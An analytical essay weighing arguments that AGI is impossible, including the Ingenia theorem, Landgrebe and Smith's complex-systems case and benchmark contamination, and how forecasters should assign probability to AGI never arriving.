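Models have continued to improve at a steady rate. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the average of 14 that Epoch gives for the period since September 2024. There is no sign so far of the plateau that Dettmers suspected was near. But he would expect steady gains from rapidly growing spending until the money or the power runs out, and his two years end in December 2027, so it is too early to say that he was wrong.

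He considers AI useful. In January 2026 he wrote that agents, AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps, should write more than 90 per cent of code and text. He also said that an AI model had written over 95 per cent of his essay against AGI, mostly from his dictation. On The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), he and Fu both stressed that the benefit of agents depends on how people use them.

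### Lawrence's comparison with perpetual motion

In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, asks readers to imagine the carmakers of 1925 racing to build a car that needs no fuel. He suggests that investing in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may be the modern equivalent.

Lawrence's argument starts from Maxwell's demon and from Landauer's bound, which ties information to entropy. He wants to find a similar law for intelligence. He has analysed a system he calls the inaccessible game, which exchanges no information with observers and whose entropy rises as fast as its constraints allow. From it he derived a principle equivalent to Landauer's. He admits that the work is still far from its goal and probably contains mathematical errors.

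Lawrence returned to the comparison in two talks, *Information, Energy and Intelligence* (March 2026) and *Information and Intelligence* (October 2026). In his slides, he concludes that intelligence has a thermodynamic cost and that information processing has physical limits, but he still poses "Same fundamental impossibility?" as a question. Norton rejects the premise that information as such has a thermodynamic cost. Even if Lawrence is right about the cost, brains and data centres already operate despite it.

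In *machine learning futures 6* (2016), Lawrence described intelligence as using information to make decisions that save energy in pursuit of a task. Lifting a tonne of water 10 metres takes at least 98,000 joules. A clever operator with a wasteful pump might get close to that figure, but no amount of intelligence could go below it. Some tasks therefore have a ceiling on how much intelligence can help, but that does not mean people have reached it.

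In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Lawrence specifies that the equivalent of perpetual motion is a "superintelligence singularity", a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself. He is not arguing against human-level AI, and he expects AI to change the world as much as the car did.

The comparison with perpetual motion is weak even for a singularity. Bhāskara's wheel would have to break a physical law on its first turn, but a self-improving machine with a supply of electricity breaks none. It would reach a thermodynamic limit only after using up the remaining gains in energy efficiency, which Ho and colleagues estimate at roughly 200-fold for conventional silicon. Other hardware may allow more. Thermodynamics does not determine how much more intelligent the extra computing would make the machine.

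## Do theorems about learning or complex systems show that AGI is impossible?

Two recent arguments are meant to show that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, however good the hardware. Both start from the premise that the mind obeys the laws of physics, and neither relies on an undiscovered ingredient such as Penrose's quantum collapse. Their conclusion is that nobody could ever find the right program. One comes from complexity theory, the study of how the computing resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and the other from the study of complex systems such as the weather, economies and brains.

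### An engineer with perfect data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle but the computation required grows so fast with the problem's size that nobody can solve large cases. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who tries to build an AGI by machine learning, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a set of examples.

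Dr Ingenia works under better conditions than any real engineer. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and contains no errors or irrelevant detail. Dr Ingenia can use any learning method for free, including methods nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, which implies that a program that behaves like a person exists. They claim only that finding such a program is infeasible.

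To prove this, they need an exact statement of the task. They write each situation s as a string of n zeros and ones, and each behaviour as a string from a finite set B. In each situation, some of these behaviours, the set Bₛ, are ones that people might display. Dr Ingenia can draw as many samples as time allows from the distribution D of situations and behaviours, and must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

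Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn at random. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a behaviour chosen at random would be human-like, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Dr Ingenia's probability of success may also be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than the same kind of limit allows.

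This is a very low standard. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in any given situation, so a random choice succeeds 1 per cent of the time. If d is 2 and situations are 100 bits long, the margin is 0.01 percentage points, so a program that succeeded 1.01 per cent of the time would pass.

### How the proof works

The proof shows that this task is NP-hard. Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For a problem of size n = 100, a computer running a billion steps a second would finish a method that takes n³ steps in a thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years for one that takes 2ⁿ steps.

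NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check fast. One example is finding numbers in a long list that add up to a given total. Checking an answer only requires adding the numbers, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, an assumption known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

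Van Rooij and colleagues start from an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true:

- some fast program of length at most k predicts y from x every time, or
- no program of length at most k is right more often than ½ + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

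The solver has to say which case it has been given. In the second case, even the best short program is barely better than a coin toss. With n = 10,000 and c = ½, its advantage is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is intractable, even though one allows perfect prediction and the other allows little more than guessing.

Ciphers help show why. Suppose y depends on x through a cipher with a secret 128-bit key. A short program containing the key predicts every y correctly, but to anyone without the key the y's look like coin tosses. Trying every key would take up to 2¹²⁸ attempts.

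Now suppose that some learning method M could always solve Dr Ingenia's task fast. Then it could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the human-like behaviour in it, and set the length limit K to k.
2. Run M on the samples to obtain a program A.
3. Test A on new samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat all this enough times to make bad luck unlikely, and keep the best score.

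If a perfect short program exists, M will find one that does noticeably better than chance. If no short program beats chance, M can't find one that does. M's best score therefore shows which case is true, so M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Since that problem is intractable, M cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem. It assumes a slightly stronger form of P ≠ NP, which also covers methods that use random choices.

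They conclude from it that no existing AI system can have solved Dr Ingenia's problem, because engineers produced all of them in a realistic amount of time. Each system must therefore go wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks, and they call such systems "decoys". They argue that building language, reasoning and perception separately wouldn't help, because if engineers could quickly learn the parts and join them, they could quickly learn the whole. Any system built in "the next few decades or so" is, they conclude, astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

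### Guerzhoy's objection

The proof's first step treats arbitrary strings of bits as situations and human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that this changes the meaning of the symbol D. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program could generate. They prove that every learning method fails on some distribution. To show that AGI by learning is intractable, they would have to prove that every method fails on the distribution of human behaviour.

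This matters because the proof would work just as well if "human behaviour" were replaced with "the correct label for an ImageNet picture". ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. The proof would then show that no method can learn to label these pictures better than chance. But in 2012 a neural network, a program made up of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are adjusted in training, learned to label them well. Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would rule out learning an even simpler task, deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

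NP-hardness describes a problem's hardest cases, and many NP-hard problems also have easy ones. Guerzhoy gives the example of SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. SAT is NP-hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly when each condition involves only two values. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is also NP-hard, but in 2006 mathematicians found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip.

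Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can exploit. Chess players make legal moves, speakers mostly follow a grammar, and photographs show objects with edges and surfaces. The 2012 network looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, an approach that suits photographs but would be useless on ciphers. Guerzhoy calls such built-in expectations inductive biases. Nobody knows whether good inductive biases exist for general intelligence, but the theorem does not rule them out.

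Guerzhoy also considers ways to repair the proof. Van Rooij has suggested that the proof's restriction to distributions a fast program could generate matters. If the brain is a computer, human behaviour is one of these, but so are enciphered messages and random gibberish, so the restriction alone doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn. A more promising repair would argue that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including ciphers, so some of their behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that learning might be easy if the data included the written working. If the data left out the secret key, nobody could learn to predict the result, but predicting it without the key is hardly a natural task.

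An AGI also wouldn't have to do this. If a woman enciphers a letter with a secret key, her neighbour can't predict what she will write, and we don't conclude that the neighbour lacks general intelligence. A machine would need to be able to use the cipher if given the key. The formula wrongly equates the ability to do people's work with the ability to predict their actions, and it counts a machine's answer as a failure if no person would have given it, even if it is better than any a person could find.

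### The restatement of 2026

Guerzhoy's critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In June of that year, van Rooij and Guest's *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* repeated the claim in a stronger form. They write that the Sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning, and they do not mention Guerzhoy's objection. In Radboud University's press release for the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says AI systems can "never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". The group does not seem to have published a reply to Guerzhoy.

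Even if one ignores his objection, the theorem does not support "never" or the death of the Sun as a timeline for AGI. It describes how the required computation grows as situations get longer, but it gives no number of years for any particular length. The original paper's "decades" does not follow from it either.

Guerzhoy (2026) makes a further argument from physics in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. Physical processes on Earth have already produced beings with human-level language, so if producing them were intractable, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The second is possible, since only a planet where it happened would have anyone to discuss it, but he thinks it is more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP. By his own objection, though, producing human-level language could be one of the easier cases of a problem that is hard in general, which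 would be a simpler explanation than either.

Evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, so it is not a counterexample to the Ingenia theorem as stated. But it counts against van Rooij and colleagues' wider conclusion that making human-level minds is intractable.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-level ability can be learned from data, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

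The theorem rules out a learning method that works on every distribution, which nobody needs. It doesn't rule out AGI or the route most AI companies are taking to it. Similarly, Mermin's theorem about flat crystals is true but doesn't apply to the sheets people make. Even a repaired proof would exclude only one route to AGI, learning from examples of what people do. Programs can also learn in other ways. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

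### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

In the same paper, Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the kind of limit they allege. Many of them, Guerzhoy finds, claim that no machine could learn a given ability from a feasible amount of data, even if the ability is computable and a machine could represent it. Landgrebe and Smith make a similar argument in terms of mathematical models.

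They set it out in a book first published in 2022, with a second edition in 2025. In the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the argument has these steps:

1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
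4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

They think the same obstacle rules out machines with the general intelligence of a crow, and they liken their conclusion to the impossibility of perpetual motion. They say overturning it would require mathematical discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus.

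Step 4 depends on Landgrebe and Smith's distinction between logic systems and complex systems. Explicit equations capture the behaviour of a logic system, such as a pendulum. In a complex system, the parts depend on one another, energy flows in and out, behaviour varies with context, and the range of possible states changes over time. They count all organisms and all of inanimate nature as complex systems. In their October 2026 paper, the argument's central formal claim is that complex systems are not ergodic.

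### Ergodicity and a losing bet

A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Die rolls are ergodic because rolling one die 6,000 times and rolling 6,000 dice once both give an average close to 3.5.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example of the opposite from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler tosses a fair coin in every round. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows each round by a factor of

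½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

a gain of 5 per cent. But a single gambler who plays for a long time gets heads about as often as tails, and one of each multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her typical growth factor per round is therefore

√0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5 per cent.

If many gamblers start with $100 each and play 100 rounds, their average wealth is about $13,150 because a few of them win huge amounts. But the typical gambler has 52 cents left, and only about one in seven has more than she started with.

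Machine learning also relies on an average. Training adjusts a model until its average error on a sample of past data is small. Its errors on later data can be expected to stay small only if those data come from the same distribution as the sample. For example, a model trained on airline passenger numbers up to 2019 would have forecast normal traffic for April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most air travel. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are always changing in this way, so no sample of human behaviour is adequate, and good results in training don't guarantee good results later.

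### From "no guarantee" to "impossible"

They are right that there is no guarantee, and AI systems often fail in conditions unlike those they were trained in. But a method without a guarantee may still work. Nobody has a guarantee that the future will resemble the past, and Guerzhoy notes that whether learning from experience succeeds depends on what the universe happens to be like. Showing that it must fail for general intelligence would require evidence about how much the world changes and in what ways.

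The gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to model. The gambler's wealth is not ergodic, but the multipliers are. Somebody who recorded them for a few hundred rounds would find 1.5 about half the time and 0.6 the other half, and could then model the whole game. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not generalise, because real complex systems lack such regular patterns. That may be true of some of them, but it does not follow from a lack of ergodicity. The atmosphere is a complex system by their definition, and forecasters predict its behaviour usefully several days ahead.

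People also learn from a limited past and then cope with new situations. Landgrebe and Smith agree, writing that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. So a physical system can act well in a changing world without a complete mathematical model of it. A changing world cannot stop a computer from doing the same unless the brain does something that no computer could do, and Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that it does. They say that the dynamics of a complex system may well be computable, but that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions. Their argument therefore depends on whether people need those equations to build the machine.

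### Does a builder need a model of the brain?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Buffalo, where Smith also works, doubts it. His *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) distinguishes emulating a system, which is doing what it does in the same way, step by step, from simulating it, which in his sense is producing the same results by any method. He thinks most AI researchers want only simulation. He adds that because human abilities vary, an AGI would only have to fall within the human range.

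Landgrebe and Smith hold machines to a standard that people can't meet. They say engineers of self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that only a mathematical proof can give. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it either, and that the useful question is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

Rapaport also finds no proof that adequate models are impossible. Landgrebe and Smith show that complex systems do not fit any known type of mathematical model, but they would also need the premise that no other type exists. Rapaport suggests that they may have overlooked possibilities, since they list only three kinds of logic that a computer can handle. He names three more, one of which researchers at Buffalo had studied for some 40 years. He adds that a textbook on complex systems that they cite says such systems "are algorithmic".

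The comparison with perpetual motion is therefore weak. Physicists can derive the conservation of energy from a more basic principle, and they have tested it in every kind of process a machine might use. Landgrebe and Smith's evidence is a long record of failed attempts to model complex systems and the opinions of physicists such as Heisenberg and Feynman. This is better evidence than Comte had about the stars, but like his, it shows only that no method is known.

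Landgrebe and Smith's own example of turbulence shows how much people can do without a complete model. Nobody can predict the swirling motion of air in detail, and Landgrebe and Smith describe how hopes of a full theory, raised in the 1940s, faded. Aircraft designers instead use approximate models, wind tunnels and test flights, and their aeroplanes fly through turbulent air every day.

In their October 2026 paper, they add that intelligence needs the whole system, because intoxication and brain disease can disable a person even when they affect only part of the brain. This shows that the brain needs its parts, but not that a different kind of machine would need them. A bird needs feathers to fly, but an aeroplane doesn't.

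Evolution is the clearest case of building something without a model of it. Variation and selection produced the human brain without anyone designing it or writing down equations for it. Plant breeders also improved wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew what a gene was. Training a neural network is similar in that engineers write the training procedure but do not work out in advance what the network will do. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that the trained network is itself a mathematical model, one that computers found by optimisation, and that no such search will find a model as good as a brain. Van Rooij and colleagues at least tried to prove a claim of this kind about what searches can find.

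The second edition of the book adds that machines cannot acquire practical intelligence, the unconscious know-how people use in everyday action, because nobody could supply the training data. But people acquire much of this know-how by practising, and a robot that practises produces its own data. Whether robots can learn enough this way is a hard engineering question.

### Simulating a brain

Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the argument that AGI must be possible because a universal computer can simulate any physical system. They call the premise a conjecture and raise two objections. First, a simulation would need the exact equations and starting state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and of its surroundings, which nobody could measure. Second, even a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path through a changing world and would not predict the world itself.

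The objection about measurement is sound if the aim is to copy a particular person particle by particle, which is impractical and will probably remain so. But a machine could be generally intelligent without being a copy of anyone.

The difficulty of predicting the world doesn't show that AGI is impossible. A simulated brain that received sights and sounds as they happened would be in the same position as the person it imitated, who is generally intelligent without being able to predict the world.

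Landgrebe and Smith make a better point against people who rely on the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, a large enough neural network can match any continuous function as closely as one likes, provided that the inputs stay within fixed bounds. They point out that the theorem does not show that training on a finite amount of data will ever find that network. They add that human behaviour may not be a fixed function at all, since how someone responds depends on what has happened before. A designer can partly deal with this by including earlier events in the input, as chatbots do to keep track of a conversation. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the theorem removes one possible obstacle, because it shows that neural networks are flexible enough to represent the behaviour, but whether training can find the right network remains in dispute.

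### What benchmark scores are worth

Many people now expect AGI because AI systems keep getting better scores on benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith argue that these scores are poor evidence. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems from public code repositories. The best systems were solving about 80 per cent of a checked subset called SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using that subset after examining 138 of its problems that a strong model had often failed. It found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, and found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

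A model that has seen the solutions scores too high, whereas some of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct answers, which makes scores too low. Both faults make the benchmark a poor measure, but only memorised solutions support the view that it overstated the models' abilities.

A company built a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, partly from non-public code, and the leading models at first scored about 23 per cent on it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that scores dropped partly because the new problems were harder.

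Their other examples are similar. Some commercial models could supply a wrong answer that testers had hidden from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such leaks. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

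They concede that none of this proves their thesis, because a flawed test does not show that the ability it measures is absent. The audits, they write, "do not by themselves supply an empirical case against" the possibility of general intelligence.

### New problems in 2026

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail better tests, in which testers keep the problems out of training and constantly replace them with new ones. They argue that machines cannot cope with material they were not trained on. Several results from 2026 are relevant to this prediction.

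ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive environments, like simple video games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard software for connecting a model to the games, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The lower figure is the fairer comparison with other models. Developers had six months to train on similar games, so part of the gain may reflect practice with the format. Even so, a rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent is hard to reconcile with the view that machines cannot adapt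 to unfamiliar problems.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, provides similar evidence. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026 and then solved the last problem no AI system had solved. But OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems, so Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about leaks apply here.

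Unsolved problems avoid that difficulty because they have no existing answers to leak. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not made public. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that results not yet in a computer-checkable form may contain errors. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Mathematicians have had little time to judge how many of the results are new and important. But if even a few of the checked proofs settle open questions, machines can already produce correct work that was not in their training data.

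Landgrebe and Smith can fairly reply that mathematics and puzzle games have fixed rules, which makes them closer to logic systems than to complex ones. So success there does not show that a machine can handle the open-ended situations Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. The evidence on less clearly defined work is more mixed.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. These are mostly software tasks with answers that testers can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research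 questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study is small and does not show whether the agents lacked judgement or only experience.

These results refute the prediction that machines can do nothing new, but they do not yet show that machines can match people in open-ended work. Landgrebe and Smith's argument does not rule out AGI, or reaching it by training ever better models. It does give good reasons to think that copying a particular brain in full detail is out of practical reach, and to expect trained systems to make mistakes when conditions change. Reducing those mistakes is an engineering problem, and nobody knows how far they can be reduced.

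## What probability should a forecaster give to "never"?

Technology forecasts usually give dates, such as a 50 per cent chance that AGI will arrive by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance by 2080. If those figures come from a curve that eventually rises to 100 per cent, the forecaster has also claimed, perhaps without noticing, that AGI is certain to arrive one day. Anyone who doubts this has to assign some probability to "never".

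Call that part π, the probability of never. Let F(t) be the probability that the technology arrives within t years if it ever arrives. Then

P(arrival by t) = (1 − π)F(t).

As t grows, F(t) approaches 1, so the chance of arrival approaches 1 − π. If π is 0.2, that chance never gets above 80 per cent.

### What a long wait shows

Suppose t years have gone by and the technology has not arrived. Either it never will, which had a probability of π at the start, or it will arrive later, which had a probability of (1 − π)(1 − F(t)). Nothing else is possible, so the new probability of never is the first figure divided by the sum of the two:

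π(t) = π / [π + (1 − π)(1 − F(t))].

Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability of never of π = 0.2, and otherwise expects a constant yearly chance of arrival with a median of 25 years, or about 2.7 per cent a year. After 25 years without arrival, 1 − F(t) is ½, so the probability of never is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one third. After 50 years without arrival, it is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2), or one half.

| Years waited | Probability of never | Chance of arrival in the next 25 years | Probability of never if arrival may be slow |
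|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| 25 | 33% | 33% | 26% |
| 50 | 50% | 25% | 31% |
| 100 | 80% | 10% | 38% |

The last column is for a forecaster who is unsure of the yearly chance and splits the 80 per cent equally between a median of 25 years and one of 250. Her probability of "never" rises much less, because she would also expect a long wait if the technology were possible but slow to develop.

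If the yearly chance is constant, a forecaster who assumes the technology will arrive always expects it in about 25 years. Müller and Bostrom (2016) remark in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that predictions about AI tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. This pattern can be reasonable, rather than a failure to learn, if forecasters also raise π or lower the yearly chance as the years pass.

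Waiting without success adds almost nothing to the probability that perpetual motion will never be achieved. Someone who trusts the conservation of energy might give such a machine one chance in a million. If waiting until the median forecast date without seeing one halves that chance, the probability of never rises from 99.9999 to 99.99995 per cent. The Paris Academy had no such law in 1775, so the long run of failed attempts mattered far more to its judgment.

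AI is a harder case. Suppose a forecaster had started with the example's figures in 1956, when the field was founded at a meeting at Dartmouth College. Seventy years without AGI would have raised her probability of "never" to 64 per cent. But the formula counts only the fact that AGI hasn't arrived. Machines that write software and prove theorems are evidence too, and they are more likely to appear if AGI is possible than if it isn't. If she thought this progress was, for illustration, five times as likely if AGI is possible, her probability of "never" would fall from 64 to 26 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith would presumably put that factor close to one, since they think success at tasks with fixed rules is weak evidence of general intelligence.

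### Using an argument that may be wrong

An impossibility argument seems to call for a probability of never of 100 per cent, but only if the argument is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this. They were writing about disasters, such as the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

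P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

Suppose the argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening if the argument is flawed. The total probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues add that a claim of complete impossibility only sets P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, to zero, so the overall probability P(X) can still be above zero.

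Their point matters most for the smallest probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger than that.

For a technology, let A mean that the impossibility argument is sound and covers the goal, not just one route to it. Somebody who gives this a 10 per cent chance, and would otherwise put 5 per cent on never, should say

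(0.10 × 1) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.145,

or 14.5 per cent.

To estimate how likely an argument is to be sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. The chance that the whole argument holds is the product of the chances that each part does. As a rough guide to error rates, they report that between 1 and 2 per cent of hospital drug doses contain a mistake, and that about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were flawed. These are mostly errors of calculation. In arguments that a technology is impossible, the model has more often been the weak part. Newcomb's figures for weight and wing area were correct, for example, and Mermin's theorem about flat crystals is still true.

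The Ingenia theorem, the proof by van Rooij and colleagues that learning to behave like a person is intractable, can be divided in the same way. A forecaster might give 99 per cent to its assumption about complexity, 98 per cent to its calculations, and 10 per cent to its claim that arbitrary strings of bits can stand for human behaviour. The product is 9.7 per cent, close to the figure in the example. Given Guerzhoy's objection, 10 per cent for the last claim seems generous. If it were 1 per cent, the probability of never would be about 6 per cent, and nearly all of that would be the 5 per cent given to reasons unrelated to the theorem, such as the possibility that people ban AGI, lose interest in it or destroy themselves first.

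A forecaster facing several doubtful arguments can add up their chances of being right to get an upper limit on the chance that at least one is right. Three arguments at 3 per cent each give at most 9 per cent. The chance can be lower if the arguments overlap, and it would be a mistake to treat a long list of weak arguments as a strong case. Some of the arguments also conflict. Penrose denies that human thought is computable, while van Rooij and colleagues assume it is for the sake of their proof.

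Independent arguments for the same conclusion strongly reinforce each other. If two arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. Noether's theorem, precise measurements and the record of every engine ever built independently support the conclusion that perpetual motion is impossible. A flaw in the law of energy conservation would also be little help to an inventor unless it appeared under workbench conditions.

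### Why nobody can score "never"

A forecast of "never" can turn out wrong, but no date can prove it right. If AGI has not arrived by 2100, it might still arrive in 2101. Forecasters therefore replace "never" with "not by the horizon", where the horizon is a date fixed in advance. For a horizon H years away, the probability is

P(not by H) = π + (1 − π)(1 − F(H)).

The probability that a technology won't arrive by a given date includes both the chance that it arrives later and the chance that it never arrives, and a forecast for a single date can't separate them. Suppose that in 2026 Ann gives a 20 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence never arrives, and otherwise expects a constant yearly chance of arrival with a median of 25 years. Ben gives no chance to "never" and also expects a constant yearly chance, but with a median of 43 years. Both forecasts give about a 70 per cent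 chance of arrival by 2100.

| Horizon | Ann's chance of no AGI | Ben's chance of no AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 61% | 68% |
| 2100 | 30% | 30% |
| 2200 | 21% | 6% |

These forecasters' answers to a question about 2100 would be too similar to distinguish them. Their forecasts for 2200 differ a lot, but nobody alive today is likely to collect on a bet about that date. In practice, people have to test a forecast of "never" by what it implies about nearer dates.

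The logarithmic score, a common way to score forecasts, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The best possible score is 0, and forecasters score best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe.

| Forecast of arrival by the horizon | Score if it does not arrive | Score if it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| One in a million | −0.000001 | −13.8 |
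| Exactly zero | 0 | Minus infinity |

Even for perpetual motion, a very small probability is a better forecast than zero. Under the logarithmic score, changing the forecast from one in a million to zero gains a millionth of a point at best and risks an infinite loss, which no number of later successes can make up. A chemist in 1890 who gave zero to the easiest of the four gold questions, whether anyone would ever turn atoms of another element into gold, would have taken that loss by 1941. The Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, penalizes this mistake much less. If the event happens, a forecast of zero gets a penalty of 1 and a forecast of 1 per cent gets 0.98.

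### How expert surveys have treated "never"

Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and 170 answered. They asked by what year the probability of high-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year. Two did so for 10 per cent, seven for 50 per cent and 28 for 90 per cent.

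The chance of arrival cannot rise above 1 − π, where π is the probability of never, so it stays below 90 per cent for ever if π is more than 10 per cent. Taken literally, the "never" answers mean that 16.5 per cent of respondents put π above 10 per cent, 4.1 per cent above one half, and 1.2 per cent above 90 per cent. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, so their median year of 2075 for a 90 per cent chance describes only the people who gave a year. They had also told everyone to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so π leaves out the risk of war or collapse.

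The sample was not typical of AI researchers. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the 170 had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were leading experts in AI.

The wording of the question also matters. Müller and Bostrom report that at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth, 41 per cent of those voting said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. But only 21 per cent said people would never understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought.

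Later surveys made it harder to answer "never". The research group AI Impacts (2022) asked AI researchers how many years it would take to reach each probability, and left a blank before the word "years". Some respondents typed "never" anyway. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that for 2022 they changed such answers to the largest number anyone else had given, and for 2023 to 100 million years. They then fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. Every gamma curve rises to 100 per cent, so the results assume that π is zero.

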